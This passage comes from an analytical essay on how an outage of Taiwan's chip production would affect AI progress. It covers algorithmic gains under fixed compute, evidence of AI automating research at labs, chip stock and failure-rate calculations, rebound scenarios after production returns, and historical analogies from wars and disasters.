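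Davidson also argues that experiments, rather than compute itself, are the input to algorithmic progress, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a lab needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level.

One objection is that labs need experiments near the size of their best models, and better algorithms don't give them more of those. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is a good argument that near-frontier experiments aren't indispensable, but a much weaker argument that labs could do without growing compute, because total experiment compute rose enormously during the same decade.

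Davidson is fairly cautious, giving a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful. They find that even with an elasticity of exactly 1, where there is no hard limit, holding compute fixed cuts the returns to extra research labour by about two-thirds. All their estimates then fall below the level at which progress would become self-reinforcing.

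For an outage of two or three years, the choice of elasticity matters less than how much useful labour AI can add. By Davidson's formula, with four times as much research labour and the same compute, progress would be 2 times as fast if the elasticity is 1, 1.8 times if it is 0.7, and 1.6 times if it is 0.5. With a hundred times as much labour, the figures are 10, 4 and 2. The choice of elasticity therefore matters mainly for labs that have already automated nearly all of their research.

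### Two economic models from autumn 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index measures AI capability by combining scores from many benchmarks. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

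To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about 4 times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably even lower, but they also think it has been rising.

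They describe two ways in which AI-driven progress could run out. First, AI may speed up only some of the work. If half of a model's training cost comes from steps that AI is good at optimising, making those steps free would only double total efficiency. Second, agents may exhaust the easy improvements. In a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small model as fast as possible, agents found savings cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Both patterns would produce a burst of progress early in a freeze, followed by a slowdown.

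Normally, better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. An outage would break that loop, because a lab could get more chips only by taking them from someone else.

Tadepalli sets two conditions for algorithmic progress to accelerate with fixed compute and staff. AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough, and the computing power needed to run it must fall fast enough, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Recent trends comfortably meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second is uncertain, since the central estimate is 1.07 against a threshold of 1, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

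When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range for each input, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure is probably too optimistic for an outage, because the model includes only the compute that AI researchers run on, and not the compute for experiments and for training new models.

That omission also affects the central estimate. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains with the growth of research staff alone. If past gains also depended on growing experiment compute, then labs put in more effort for each gain than the comparison implies. Using Ho and Whitfill's mix of staff and compute would lower the estimate from 1.07 to about 0.8, below the threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes errors in both directions in some earlier analyses. They used estimates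 of software progress that were too low, which made an explosion look less likely, but they also ignored innovations that help mainly at larger scale, which made it look more likely.

### How much research AI already does

AI already does a substantial part of the research at leading labs. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), though none of that work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of discovery, however, because writing more code doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more good ideas.

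The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

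Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as evidence against strong bottlenecks, because AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace without running short of compute. The result is evidence against a twofold limit on the speedup, but a sixfold limit, which Epoch AI's elasticity implies, would still allow a doubling. Davidson accepts that bottlenecks could appear later, and that progress might be much slower if labs could not keep increasing the scale of training.

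The larger problem with applying this evidence to an outage is that Anthropic's researchers were not working on fixed hardware. The world's stock of AI chips was growing quickly throughout the period, so the absence of a bottleneck is weak evidence of what would happen once deliveries stopped. In a freeze, AI systems doing research would also compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants rose 100-fold in six months.

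AI is also weakest at judging what is worth trying, which is the skill a lab would need most if experiments were scarce. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models do much better at tasks with answers a computer can check, so they would help labs make software run faster on existing chips but would help less in choosing the few large experiments labs could still run.

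### A range for progress during a freeze

The table below is an illustration based on the research equation. The low case starts from progress of 1.5 times a year, the estimated rate at small scale, because most of the progress beyond that may have come from training ever larger models. It sets β at 1 and assumes research staff don't grow. The high case starts from 3 times a year, sets β at 0.5, and assumes research staff keep growing 2.3 times a year or AI supplies the equivalent.

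| Length of freeze | Low | High | Trend at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4× | 2.5× | 3× |
| 2 years | 1.8× | 5.1× | 9× |
| 3 years | 2.2× | 9.2× | 27× |

Progress could be faster if AI had already sped it up before the outage. If AI had doubled the exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, the two-year gain would be 5- to 10-fold, even with no further growth in research labour. That is still far below the 81-fold gain that the faster trend would have produced, because researchers who find ideas faster also use up the easy ones sooner.

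A self-sustaining acceleration would fall outside the range. Based on evidence from 2026, that seems unlikely if an outage began now, because AI's contribution was still below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated and people were involved in all of the work. It becomes more plausible if an outage starts after labs have automated most of their research.

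## How large would the jump be when production returned?

If Taiwan's fabs returned to full production after a two-year outage, the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.4-fold in the following year, close to its growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year before the outage. After a four-year outage, it would grow about 3.2-fold in the first year. That would be faster than before the outage, but it would start from so low a base that the world would still have only about 5% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

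### How fast computing power was growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so averages that start in 2022 are higher. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year. The total stock tripled in 2025, but its growth will slow to 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

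Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. They could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026. By contrast, the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### The calculation

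In this illustrative calculation, the stock of AI chips at the start of the outage is 1. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, new chips are arriving just before the outage at a yearly rate of ln 2.5, or about 0.92 of the stock. Without an outage, the stock would gain 1.5 over the next year rather than 0.92, because production would keep rising.

Sales data give a similar ratio. The chips that Epoch AI lists for the third quarter of 2025 add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, a rate of 15.6 million a year. Manufacturers had sold about 16 million in total by then.

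Three more quantities are needed:

- *s* is the share of production that survives the outage.
- *T* is the length of the outage in years.
- *h* is the yearly improvement in computing power per wafer from better designs.

If no chips fail, the stock at restoration is 1 + 0.92*sT*. A first full year at the old wafer volume then adds 0.92*h<sup>T</sup>*.

Here *s* is 0.1, because an outage would stop about 90% of production, and *h* is 1.35, near the top of the plausible range for design work during an outage. After a two-year outage, the stock is 1.18 when production returns, and the first year adds 1.67, for a total of 2.85. On the old trend, the stock would have reached 2.5<sup>3</sup>, or 15.6, over the same three years.

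| Length of outage | Stock at restoration | Added in first restored year | Growth in that year | Share of old trend at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.09 | 1.24 | 2.1× | 37% |
| 2 years | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.4× | 18% |
| 3 years | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2.8× | 9% |
| 4 years | 1.37 | 3.04 | 3.2× | 5% |

For example, if there were 50 million H100-equivalents when the outage began, there would be 59 million after two years and 143 million after three. Without the outage, there would have been about 780 million by then.

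The shortfall is so large because better designs are only part of normal growth. Dean forecast that the stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chip efficiency improving 1.35-fold and production volume growing 1.65-fold. An outage would stop the growth in volume, the larger of the two factors. After a two-year outage, the restored fabs would make 1.8 times as much computing power per year as before, compared with 6.25 times if the old trend had continued.

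A restart at full volume would produce a brief burst of growth that the yearly figures don't show. If the fabs restarted this way after two years, the stock would grow 35% in the first three months, compared with 26% in a normal quarter. By the last quarter of the first year, growth would have slowed to 17%, because the fabs would be adding the same number of chips to a larger stock. If production instead rose steadily from 10% to 100% of the old volume over that year, the stock would grow only about 7% in the first quarter.

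### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest. The percentages are shares of the old trend at the end of the first year of restored production.

| Assumption | Growth after 2-year outage | Share of trend | Growth after 4-year outage | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.4× | 18% | 3.2× | 5% |
| No design improvement | 1.8× | 13% | 1.7× | 2% |
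| Designs improve 10% a year | 1.9× | 15% | 2.0× | 3% |
| Production recovers steadily over the year | 1.8× | 13% | 2.2× | 3% |
| Restored capacity is twice the old | 3.8× | 29% | 5.5× | 8% |
| 30% of production survives | 2.1× | 21% | 2.4× | 5% |
| Three months' old production is waiting in stock | 2.6× | 20% | 3.4× | 5% |
| 5% of chips fail each year | 2.5× | 17% | 3.5× | 4% |
| 30% of chips fail each year | 2.8× | 12% | 5.9× | 3% |

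After a short outage, a year-long recovery would reduce growth by about as much as having no design improvements at all. The fabs would also probably start with chips they had made before, which would delay the new designs. After a two-year outage, the stock would then grow 1.8-fold in the first year and about 2.1-fold in the second, both below normal growth, even if the second year's chips had three years of design improvements.

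Doubling capacity would have the largest effect on the world's computing power. It would take about 17 months at Dean's rate for normal expansion, and it would be harder with Taiwan's engineers and suppliers cut off. However, chipmakers might not need more logic fabs. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Restored fabs could therefore make many more AI chips by making fewer phone chips, if packaging and memory also expanded. New packaging plants outside Taiwan could add more to a rebound than new fabs would.

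Memory makers in South Korea could build up stocks until production returned. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled memory before US export controls, and Epoch AI's figures for late 2024 fit those reports. Arizona's fabs could also accumulate logic chips that nobody could package. If they made logic chips at a fifth of the old worldwide rate for two years, they would accumulate almost five months' worth of the old production. But once production returned, those chips would need the same packaging plants as newly made ones. If packaging were the bottleneck, the stockpile would not increase the number of accelerators finished in the first year.

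Buyers could install finished chips stranded in Taiwan within weeks. If those chips amounted to three months of pre-outage production, they would raise the stock of AI computing power by 19% after a two-year outage, about as much as ten weeks of normal growth.

Growth after an outage is a poor measure of how much computing power the world would have. If 30% of production survived, the growth afterwards would be smaller than in the starting case, but the world would have more chips. Chip failures during the outage would make the later growth larger by shrinking the stock it starts from.

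The comparison also depends on what growth would otherwise have been. If sales had already slowed to doubling each year, growth in the first year of restored production after a two-year outage would be 2.1-fold, slightly faster than before. With the older estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth, it would be 2.8-fold, well below the previous pace.

Measuring the jump in H100-equivalents could understate it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this unit measures only a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. AI agents also need fast memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. If designers kept improving memory and connections during an outage, the number of agents that companies could run might jump more than the table suggests.

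### How long the old chips would last

Epoch AI's chip counts do not subtract chips that break or are retired, because this makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 84% of it is less than two years old. After a four-year outage, about three-quarters of it would be more than four years old, so failures would matter much more.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the claim comes from an anonymous architect at Google, apparently in a paid interview. Companies' statements suggest much longer lives. Google has said that some of its chips were still running at full load after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had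 never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, provides better data, though estimates based on it differ widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that chips fail at a rate of 0.3 a year, based on an average GPU life of 2.8 years on Titan. Only about 41% would survive three years at that rate. Goedecke notes that more than 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled section were still working after three years, which implies a loss of less than 2% a year. Cooling explains some of the difference. Some of the early GPUs also failed unusually soon, and replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. A failure rate of 0.3 a year is therefore a pessimistic assumption for modern data centres.

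Newer evidence comes from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about a third of these interruptions. That implies faults in about 3% of GPUs a year if each server holds eight, or 7% if it holds four. The number of chips permanently lost could be lower, because a fault can interrupt a job without destroying the chip.

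But repairs would be harder than usual. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. In an outage, vendors could run short of spare parts from Taiwan, and operators might have to take parts from some broken servers to fix others. A loss of around 5% a year seems a reasonable guess for a well-run data centre, but the loss could be considerably higher if parts ran out.

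Developers often stop using chips for frontier training before the chips wear out. Among recent designs, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. This interval mostly reflects the arrival of better chips. If none arrived, developers would have good reason to keep using the old ones.

### What better algorithms would add

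During a two-year outage, algorithms might become 1.8 to 5.1 times as efficient. Together with the small growth in the stock of chips, this would multiply effective compute by 2.1 to 6 before the fabs reopened. Developers would already be using most of those gains, so including them in the jump would count them twice. The new chips would then multiply effective compute by the same 2.4 as before.

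Scale-dependent improvements can add to that. In small-scale tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with training compute to the power of 0.28. If training runs grow in line with the stock of chips, 2.5-fold growth in compute in a normal year brings a further gain of about 1.3-fold from such improvements, for a total of 3.2-fold.

A two-year outage would lead to a larger jump only if researchers discovered new scale-dependent methods while the fabs were closed, because it would not increase the gain from methods that developers already had. If they found one whose advantage grew as quickly as the Transformer's, which is a generous assumption, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold in the first year after production returned, compared with the normal 3.2-fold. After a four-year outage, it would grow 6.2-fold.

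These figures leave out other algorithmic progress, which would continue in both cases. They are generous because discoveries as important as the Transformer are rare. If production recovered slowly over the year, growth after a two-year outage would be only 2.5-fold, even with the new method.

A method that works only in larger training runs could produce a more sudden gain, but developers may be able to do those runs without waiting for new chips.

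### The total stock and the largest training run

The total stock of chips limits how many AI systems the world can run, but the capability of the best model depends more on how much computing power one developer can use to train it. That amount has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the computing power of chips sold, partly because developers use more chips at once and train for longer.

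The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have finished it in about 17 hours if they could have worked together at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. In practice they could not, because they are in different places and belong to different companies. Still, a single run could become much larger without any growth in the total stock.

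A lab could also shift computing power to a training run from other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers that year. In 2024, only about a tenth of its research compute went to final training runs. If that was still true, a run that used all of its research compute would be about ten times as large. OpenAI would have to stop its other experiments, so a smaller shift is more likely. But a lab could make any such shift during the outage, which would leave less to gain from it when production returned.

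When production returned, one developer's computing power could still grow much faster than the world's. Suppose a lab has 10% of the world's chips after a two-year outage and buys 30% of the new ones. Its computing power would grow 5.2-fold in the first restored year, while everyone else's would grow 2.1-fold. After a four-year outage, the lab's would grow 7.7-fold. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025, so growth in the two-year case would be only modestly faster.

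The lab would then have to connect its chips. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Companies that finished such sites during an outage could fill them when chips arrived.

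Larger runs also fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, so it would do useful work only 44% of the time. Their method restarts only the affected group of GPUs while the others continue, which raises the figure to 80%. Engineers could develop software like this during an outage because they could test it on existing clusters.

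### When growth would exceed its old rate

The table shows the minimum number of wafers, as a percentage of the old yearly volume, that restored fabs would have to produce for the total stock to grow more than 2.5-fold in the first year. It assumes that 10% of production survived and that no chips failed.

| Length of outage | Designs improve 35% a year | Designs improve 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
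| 1 year | 132% | 162% |
| 2 years | 106% | 160% |
| 3 years | 85% | 157% |
| 4 years | 67% | 153% |

After a blockade of one or two years that left the fabs intact, growth in computing power would probably just resume, without a jump. If production took six months to climb from 10% to 100% of its old volume and then stayed there, first-year output would be about 78% of a normal year's. That would be too little for a jump after an outage of up to three years. It would be enough after four years, but only if chip designs had kept improving quickly and the fabs could make the new ones immediately.

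Outages that long are more likely if the fabs have been destroyed, which would also make a fast restart impossible. If production climbed steadily from 10% to 100% of its old volume over five years, first-year output would average 19% of that volume. After a four-year outage, the stock would grow about 1.4-fold in the first year of renewed production, even with designs improving 35% annually.

The total stock would be most likely to jump if most of the industry were intact but unable to deliver chips for several years. For example, an embargo after an invasion might keep Taiwan's undamaged fabs closed until a political settlement. Or companies might build enough replacement fabs elsewhere but have to wait for packaging plants. By the time those plants opened, the fabs could already be making newer designs in volume and have a stockpile of unpackaged chips.

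## Would AI compute return to its old trend or stay permanently behind?

AI computing power would probably stay below its old path for years after an outage, even while it grew quickly. Returning to that path would take several years of growth well above normal, which would require chipmakers to have far more capacity than before. Economic history has examples of both outcomes. Bombed Japanese cities regained their old size relative to the country's other cities within about 20 years, but economies usually don't make up the output they lose in a crisis.

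### Three paths after a two-year outage

Suppose the stock of AI chips had been growing 2.5-fold a year when an outage stopped 90% of production for two years. When the outage ended, the world would have about 19% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The table shows three scenarios for what could happen next. The percentages compare computing power with what it would have been without the outage, and the lag is how much later the world reaches a given amount of computing power than it otherwise would have.

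| Path | Growth after restoration | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full catch-up | 3.5× a year for five years, then 2.5× | 26% | 51% | 100% | None |
| Partial catch-up | 3.2× a year for three years, then 2.5× | 24% | 40% | 40% | 1 year |
| Permanent level loss | 2.5× a year throughout | 19% | 19% | 19% | 1.8 years |

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first because they differ by only seven percentage points after one year. A restart at full volume would bring growth of about 2.4-fold in the first year, which is closest to the path of permanent loss. To do better, chipmakers would have to expand production quickly after restarting it.

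### Fast growth from a low base

Fast growth in AI computing power after chip supply was restored would partly reflect how far the stock had fallen behind. Ukraine's output, for example, fell by more than a third in the second quarter of 2022, after Russia's invasion, and grew 19.3% over the following year, according to Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) in a study of wars for the International Monetary Fund. Few countries grow that fast, but a fall of a third followed by a rise of 19.3% still leaves output about 20% below where it started.

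Japan needed a much longer period of fast growth to recover. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) reports that Japanese manufacturing output fell 87% between 1941 and 1946. Output regained its wartime peak only in the early 1960s, which implies growth of about 14% a year for some 15 years. It didn't return to its earlier trend until near the end of the 1960s.

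Analysts could also miss the gap if they drew a new trend line through the lower figures. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) describes this happening in the United States, where the gap between actual and potential output closed largely because economists lowered their estimates of potential output. If forecasters did the same with AI chips, computing power could appear to be back on trend while remaining far below its old path.

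### What could bring compute back

Money would not be the main obstacle, at least if the outage spared the rest of the world economy. AI companies could double TSMC's investment with about a twentieth of what they were spending in 2026. Developers would also still have some of the money they couldn't spend on chips during the outage. At first, that money would mostly push up prices, because the restored fabs could make only a limited number of chips. High prices would then give chipmakers a reason to expand.

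Whole economies can recover in a similar way. When a war destroys factories and machines, each remaining one becomes more valuable, which attracts investment. In a model by Balima and colleagues, this investment makes the effect of the destruction fade unless something else holds investment back. They give Germany, Japan and Vietnam as examples of rapid rebuilding.

Better algorithms could also increase demand for chips. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025, after DeepSeek's efficient models had led some people to predict that companies would need fewer chips. Larger training runs become more attractive if the same computing power trains a better model, and customers can use AI services for more of the work that people do now if those services become cheaper. Spending on AI chips rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving, although that doesn't prove that better algorithms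 caused the increase. If the argument is right, two years of algorithmic progress during an outage would make buyers willing to pay more for each new chip than before.

In the long run, computing power depends on how many chips the industry makes each year, because new chips soon outnumber those left from the outage. If computing power normally grew 2.5-fold a year and better designs contributed a factor of 1.35, the number of wafers used for AI must have been growing about 1.85-fold a year, or 3.4-fold over two years. To return to the old path after a two-year outage, chipmakers would have to make 3.4 times as many AI wafers a year as they did before it, and then keep expanding at the old rate.

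If they instead restarted at the old volume, with designs that had improved 35% a year, and then expanded at the old rate, computing power would settle at about 29% of the level on its old path. It would lag that path by about 16 months, so the better designs would have shortened the two-year delay by eight months. If designs had improved only 10% a year, they would have shortened it by about two and a half months.

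If replacement fabs matched Taiwan's old volume and Taiwan's own fabs then returned, total chip production would double and computing power would settle at about 58% of its old path. Chipmakers could also switch production from phone chips to AI chips. If the fabs survived the outage, this capacity would still be available afterward, whereas without an outage the AI industry would have been using it up.

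Companies might be reluctant to build replacement fabs if they expected Taiwan's to reopen. A fab takes years to build and more years to pay off. If Taiwan's fabs reopened soon after a replacement was finished, chip prices could fall before the new fab's owner had recovered the cost. Private companies would probably build too few fabs unless governments paid part of the cost or large buyers guaranteed orders. Governments would have a strong reason to help, because they would have just seen the harm of depending on one island for chips.

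Once built, replacement fabs would add to computing power even if they lost money, because their owners would keep running them as long as chips sold for more than they cost to make. But chipmakers with too much capacity would stop building more, so a few years of rapid growth could be followed by a slump in investment. Twice the old volume would be little more than half of what buyers would have wanted on the old path, but it could be far too much if AI revenue had collapsed.

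### What could make the loss permanent

Fear of another war could hurt investment for longer than the destruction of machines would. Balima and colleagues find that output in countries where wars are fought falls about 3% at first and 7% within five years, and that the loss persists after a decade. If peace holds, countries typically recover only about half of the lost output in the first five years. Workers return to civilian jobs fairly quickly, but investment and productivity stay weak because investors remain cautious and companies struggle to borrow. About 40% of conflicts restart within five years, and in those cases output doesn't recover at all.

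This matters for Taiwan because a blockade could end without settling the dispute that caused it. Chipmakers might then repair their existing fabs but build new ones elsewhere, at higher cost and with less experienced staff. TSMC would be in a better position than most companies. Balima and colleagues find that exporters and companies with strong finances gain staff and become more productive after a conflict, while financially weak companies remain short of equipment.

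Some of TSMC's smaller suppliers could be in the weaker group, and TSMC can't make chips without them. In the last months of the Second World War, bombed Japanese plants lost nearly three-quarters of their output, according to US Strategic Bombing Survey figures cited by Davis and Weinstein. Undamaged plants in the same cities lost just over half, compared with a quarter for plants in cities that escaped bombing. Damage to suppliers was a major reason undamaged plants lost output. For example, a steel works in Nagasaki almost stopped making electric steel after an attack destroyed the plant that made its carbon electrodes.

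The industry would also have missed two years of learning. Engineers would have made little progress on new manufacturing processes, and AI developers would have had little practice with larger clusters. Some skilled staff would have died, emigrated or taken other jobs.

During an outage, companies that already owned many chips could charge more for using them. Cloud companies that had borrowed to build data centres would earn nothing from the empty ones, and some might go bankrupt. Their buildings and power connections would survive under new owners, so the greater harm might be that lenders became less willing to finance the next round of data centres. AI companies could raise their prices, but with a fixed stock of chips they couldn't serve many more customers, and a recession would leave customers with less to spend.

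Past wars are a poor guide to how deep that recession would be, because hardly any of them cut off a product that so many other industries needed. Balima and colleagues estimate that a major conflict lowers output in neighbouring countries and trading partners by about 1% or less in the first two years, and that the loss then fades. Bloomberg Economics' estimate of South Korea's loss of output in a war over Taiwan is many times larger.

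Banking crises may be a closer comparison if the outage caused investors to lose faith in AI. In data for 190 countries, Cerra and Saxena found a persistent output loss of 10% after banking crises, 5% after balance-of-payments crises (when a country runs short of foreign currency) and 15% when both struck together. Growth returned to its usual rate without a fast rebound first, as in the permanent level loss path. Output in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade after the 2008 global financial crisis, according to *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena.

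Computing has also had a lasting break in trend. Epoch AI notes that spending on computing hardware rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash and was only about 0.6% in 2025. One possible reason is that most people and companies already had the computers they needed. Epoch AI thinks spending on AI could escape this limit if AI becomes able to do most human work, because companies might then spend as much on computing as they now spend on wages, which make up about 60% of US GDP.

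If the number of AI wafers kept growing 1.85-fold a year at constant prices, spending would reach even that hundredfold increase in seven or eight years. Faster economic growth would raise the limit, but spending couldn't outgrow the economy forever.

A slowdown of this kind would make the old trend unreachable, but it would also reduce the loss caused by the outage, since growth would have slowed anyway. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a lag of 1.8 years leaves the world with 19% of what it would otherwise have. If spending had levelled off and only better designs were adding to growth, at 1.35-fold a year, the same lag would leave it with 58%.

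### Overhangs in other technologies

The case for a rebound in AI would be stronger if interrupted technologies usually caught up afterwards. A researcher looked for examples of this in a survey that readers discussed on the AI Impacts blog and found almost none.

The researcher went through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 entries, mostly on the cost and production of technologies, and from 21 case studies of whether progress ever jumped suddenly. A clear example of an overhang would show a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, would have to cause the pause, and an important input would have to keep improving during it. The researcher also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

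The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. When drivers began using them, the record rose very quickly for two years, almost reached its old trend, and then stalled again. Hardly anyone was spending much money on fast cars, which may be why nobody had fitted a jet engine sooner.

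Other candidates failed for different reasons. Optical cables paused and then returned to their trend, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Alcohol consumption in the United States was lower after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that production had suddenly become cheaper. Nuclear power became much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Its supporters hope that looser rules would bring costs back to 1960s levels, but don't expect them to fall to where the 1960s trend would have put them by now.

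The researcher suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people move to other fields during a pause, and the input may improve more slowly when one of its main customers stops buying. The researcher concluded that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to resume at its old rate or a slower one than to catch up.

This is good evidence that overhangs are rare, but weaker evidence about what happens when the conditions for one are met. Few of the graphs seem to include an outside interruption during which an important input kept improving. In the clearest such case, progress sped up sharply afterwards.

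A reader proposed American aircraft carriers as another example of an overhang. Treaties and tight budgets limited shipbuilding between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and by the reader's count the carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during World War II. The researcher replied that the available naval data were unreliable and that a navy's size depends mostly on how much its country spends. If so, the carriers are better evidence for the effect of emergency state funding than for an overhang.

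Another reader, on the AI Impacts blog, replied that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend more on computing power, which improves separately. But an outage, unlike a pause, would also stop the supply of computing power. In the land speed case, this would be like engineers improving jet engines on paper while the engine factories stood idle.

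Some of the reasons to expect no catch-up would also be weaker in an outage than under a government ban on AI. People would still use AI and want more of it, so investors and researchers would have less reason to leave the field. But chip companies would have little to sell, so they would have less money to design the next generation of chips.

### Cities and economies after large shocks

The most hopeful historical evidence comes from Japanese cities. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* compared the populations of 303 cities before and after the Allied bombing in the Second World War. The typical city regained its old share of the population within about 15 years, or 20 after allowing for its prewar growth rate. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends. Reconstruction money contributed little to the recovery, partly because the government spent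 so little. In the four most heavily damaged cities, it explained less than one percentage point of population growth that ranged from 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960.

Davis and Weinstein's later study of eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities found that cities tended to recover even the particular industries they had before. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not. One Japanese business district also failed to regain its pre-war position after a requisition forced offices to move.

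These studies measure each city's share of the national total, so they can't show whether the total recovered. If every city lost half its factories, the shares would stay the same but the country would be much poorer. Taiwan could likewise regain its old share of chip production while the world had far less computing power than it would have had without the outage.

Studies of total output are less encouraging. Hsiang and Jina, in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, used data on 6,700 tropical cyclones and found that a severe one leaves incomes 7.4% lower two decades later. They found no support for the more hopeful theories, which Hsiang described in a presentation, that countries return to trend or even "build back better". War may be a partial exception. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partly rebounds after civil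 wars but not significantly after financial crises.

The sizes of these losses don't carry over to AI chips, because economies grow much more slowly than AI computing power. The 7.4% loss undoes almost four years of average development. If computing power were growing 2.5-fold a year, it would make up a larger loss of 10% in about six weeks. A two-year outage would leave a far deeper gap, more like the one left by the collapse of Japanese manufacturing, after which Japan took more than 20 years to return to trend.

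Like the bombed Japanese cities, chipmaking could keep much of what makes it productive after an attack. TSMC's customers, foreign toolmakers and fabs abroad would still exist, as would many of its engineers if they could get to safety, and demand for chips would be strong. But Davis and Weinstein think the cities recovered mainly because bombs could not destroy the advantages of their locations, such as rivers, coasts and plains. Taiwan's advantage in chips comes mostly from having many experienced people and suppliers close together, and they can move away.

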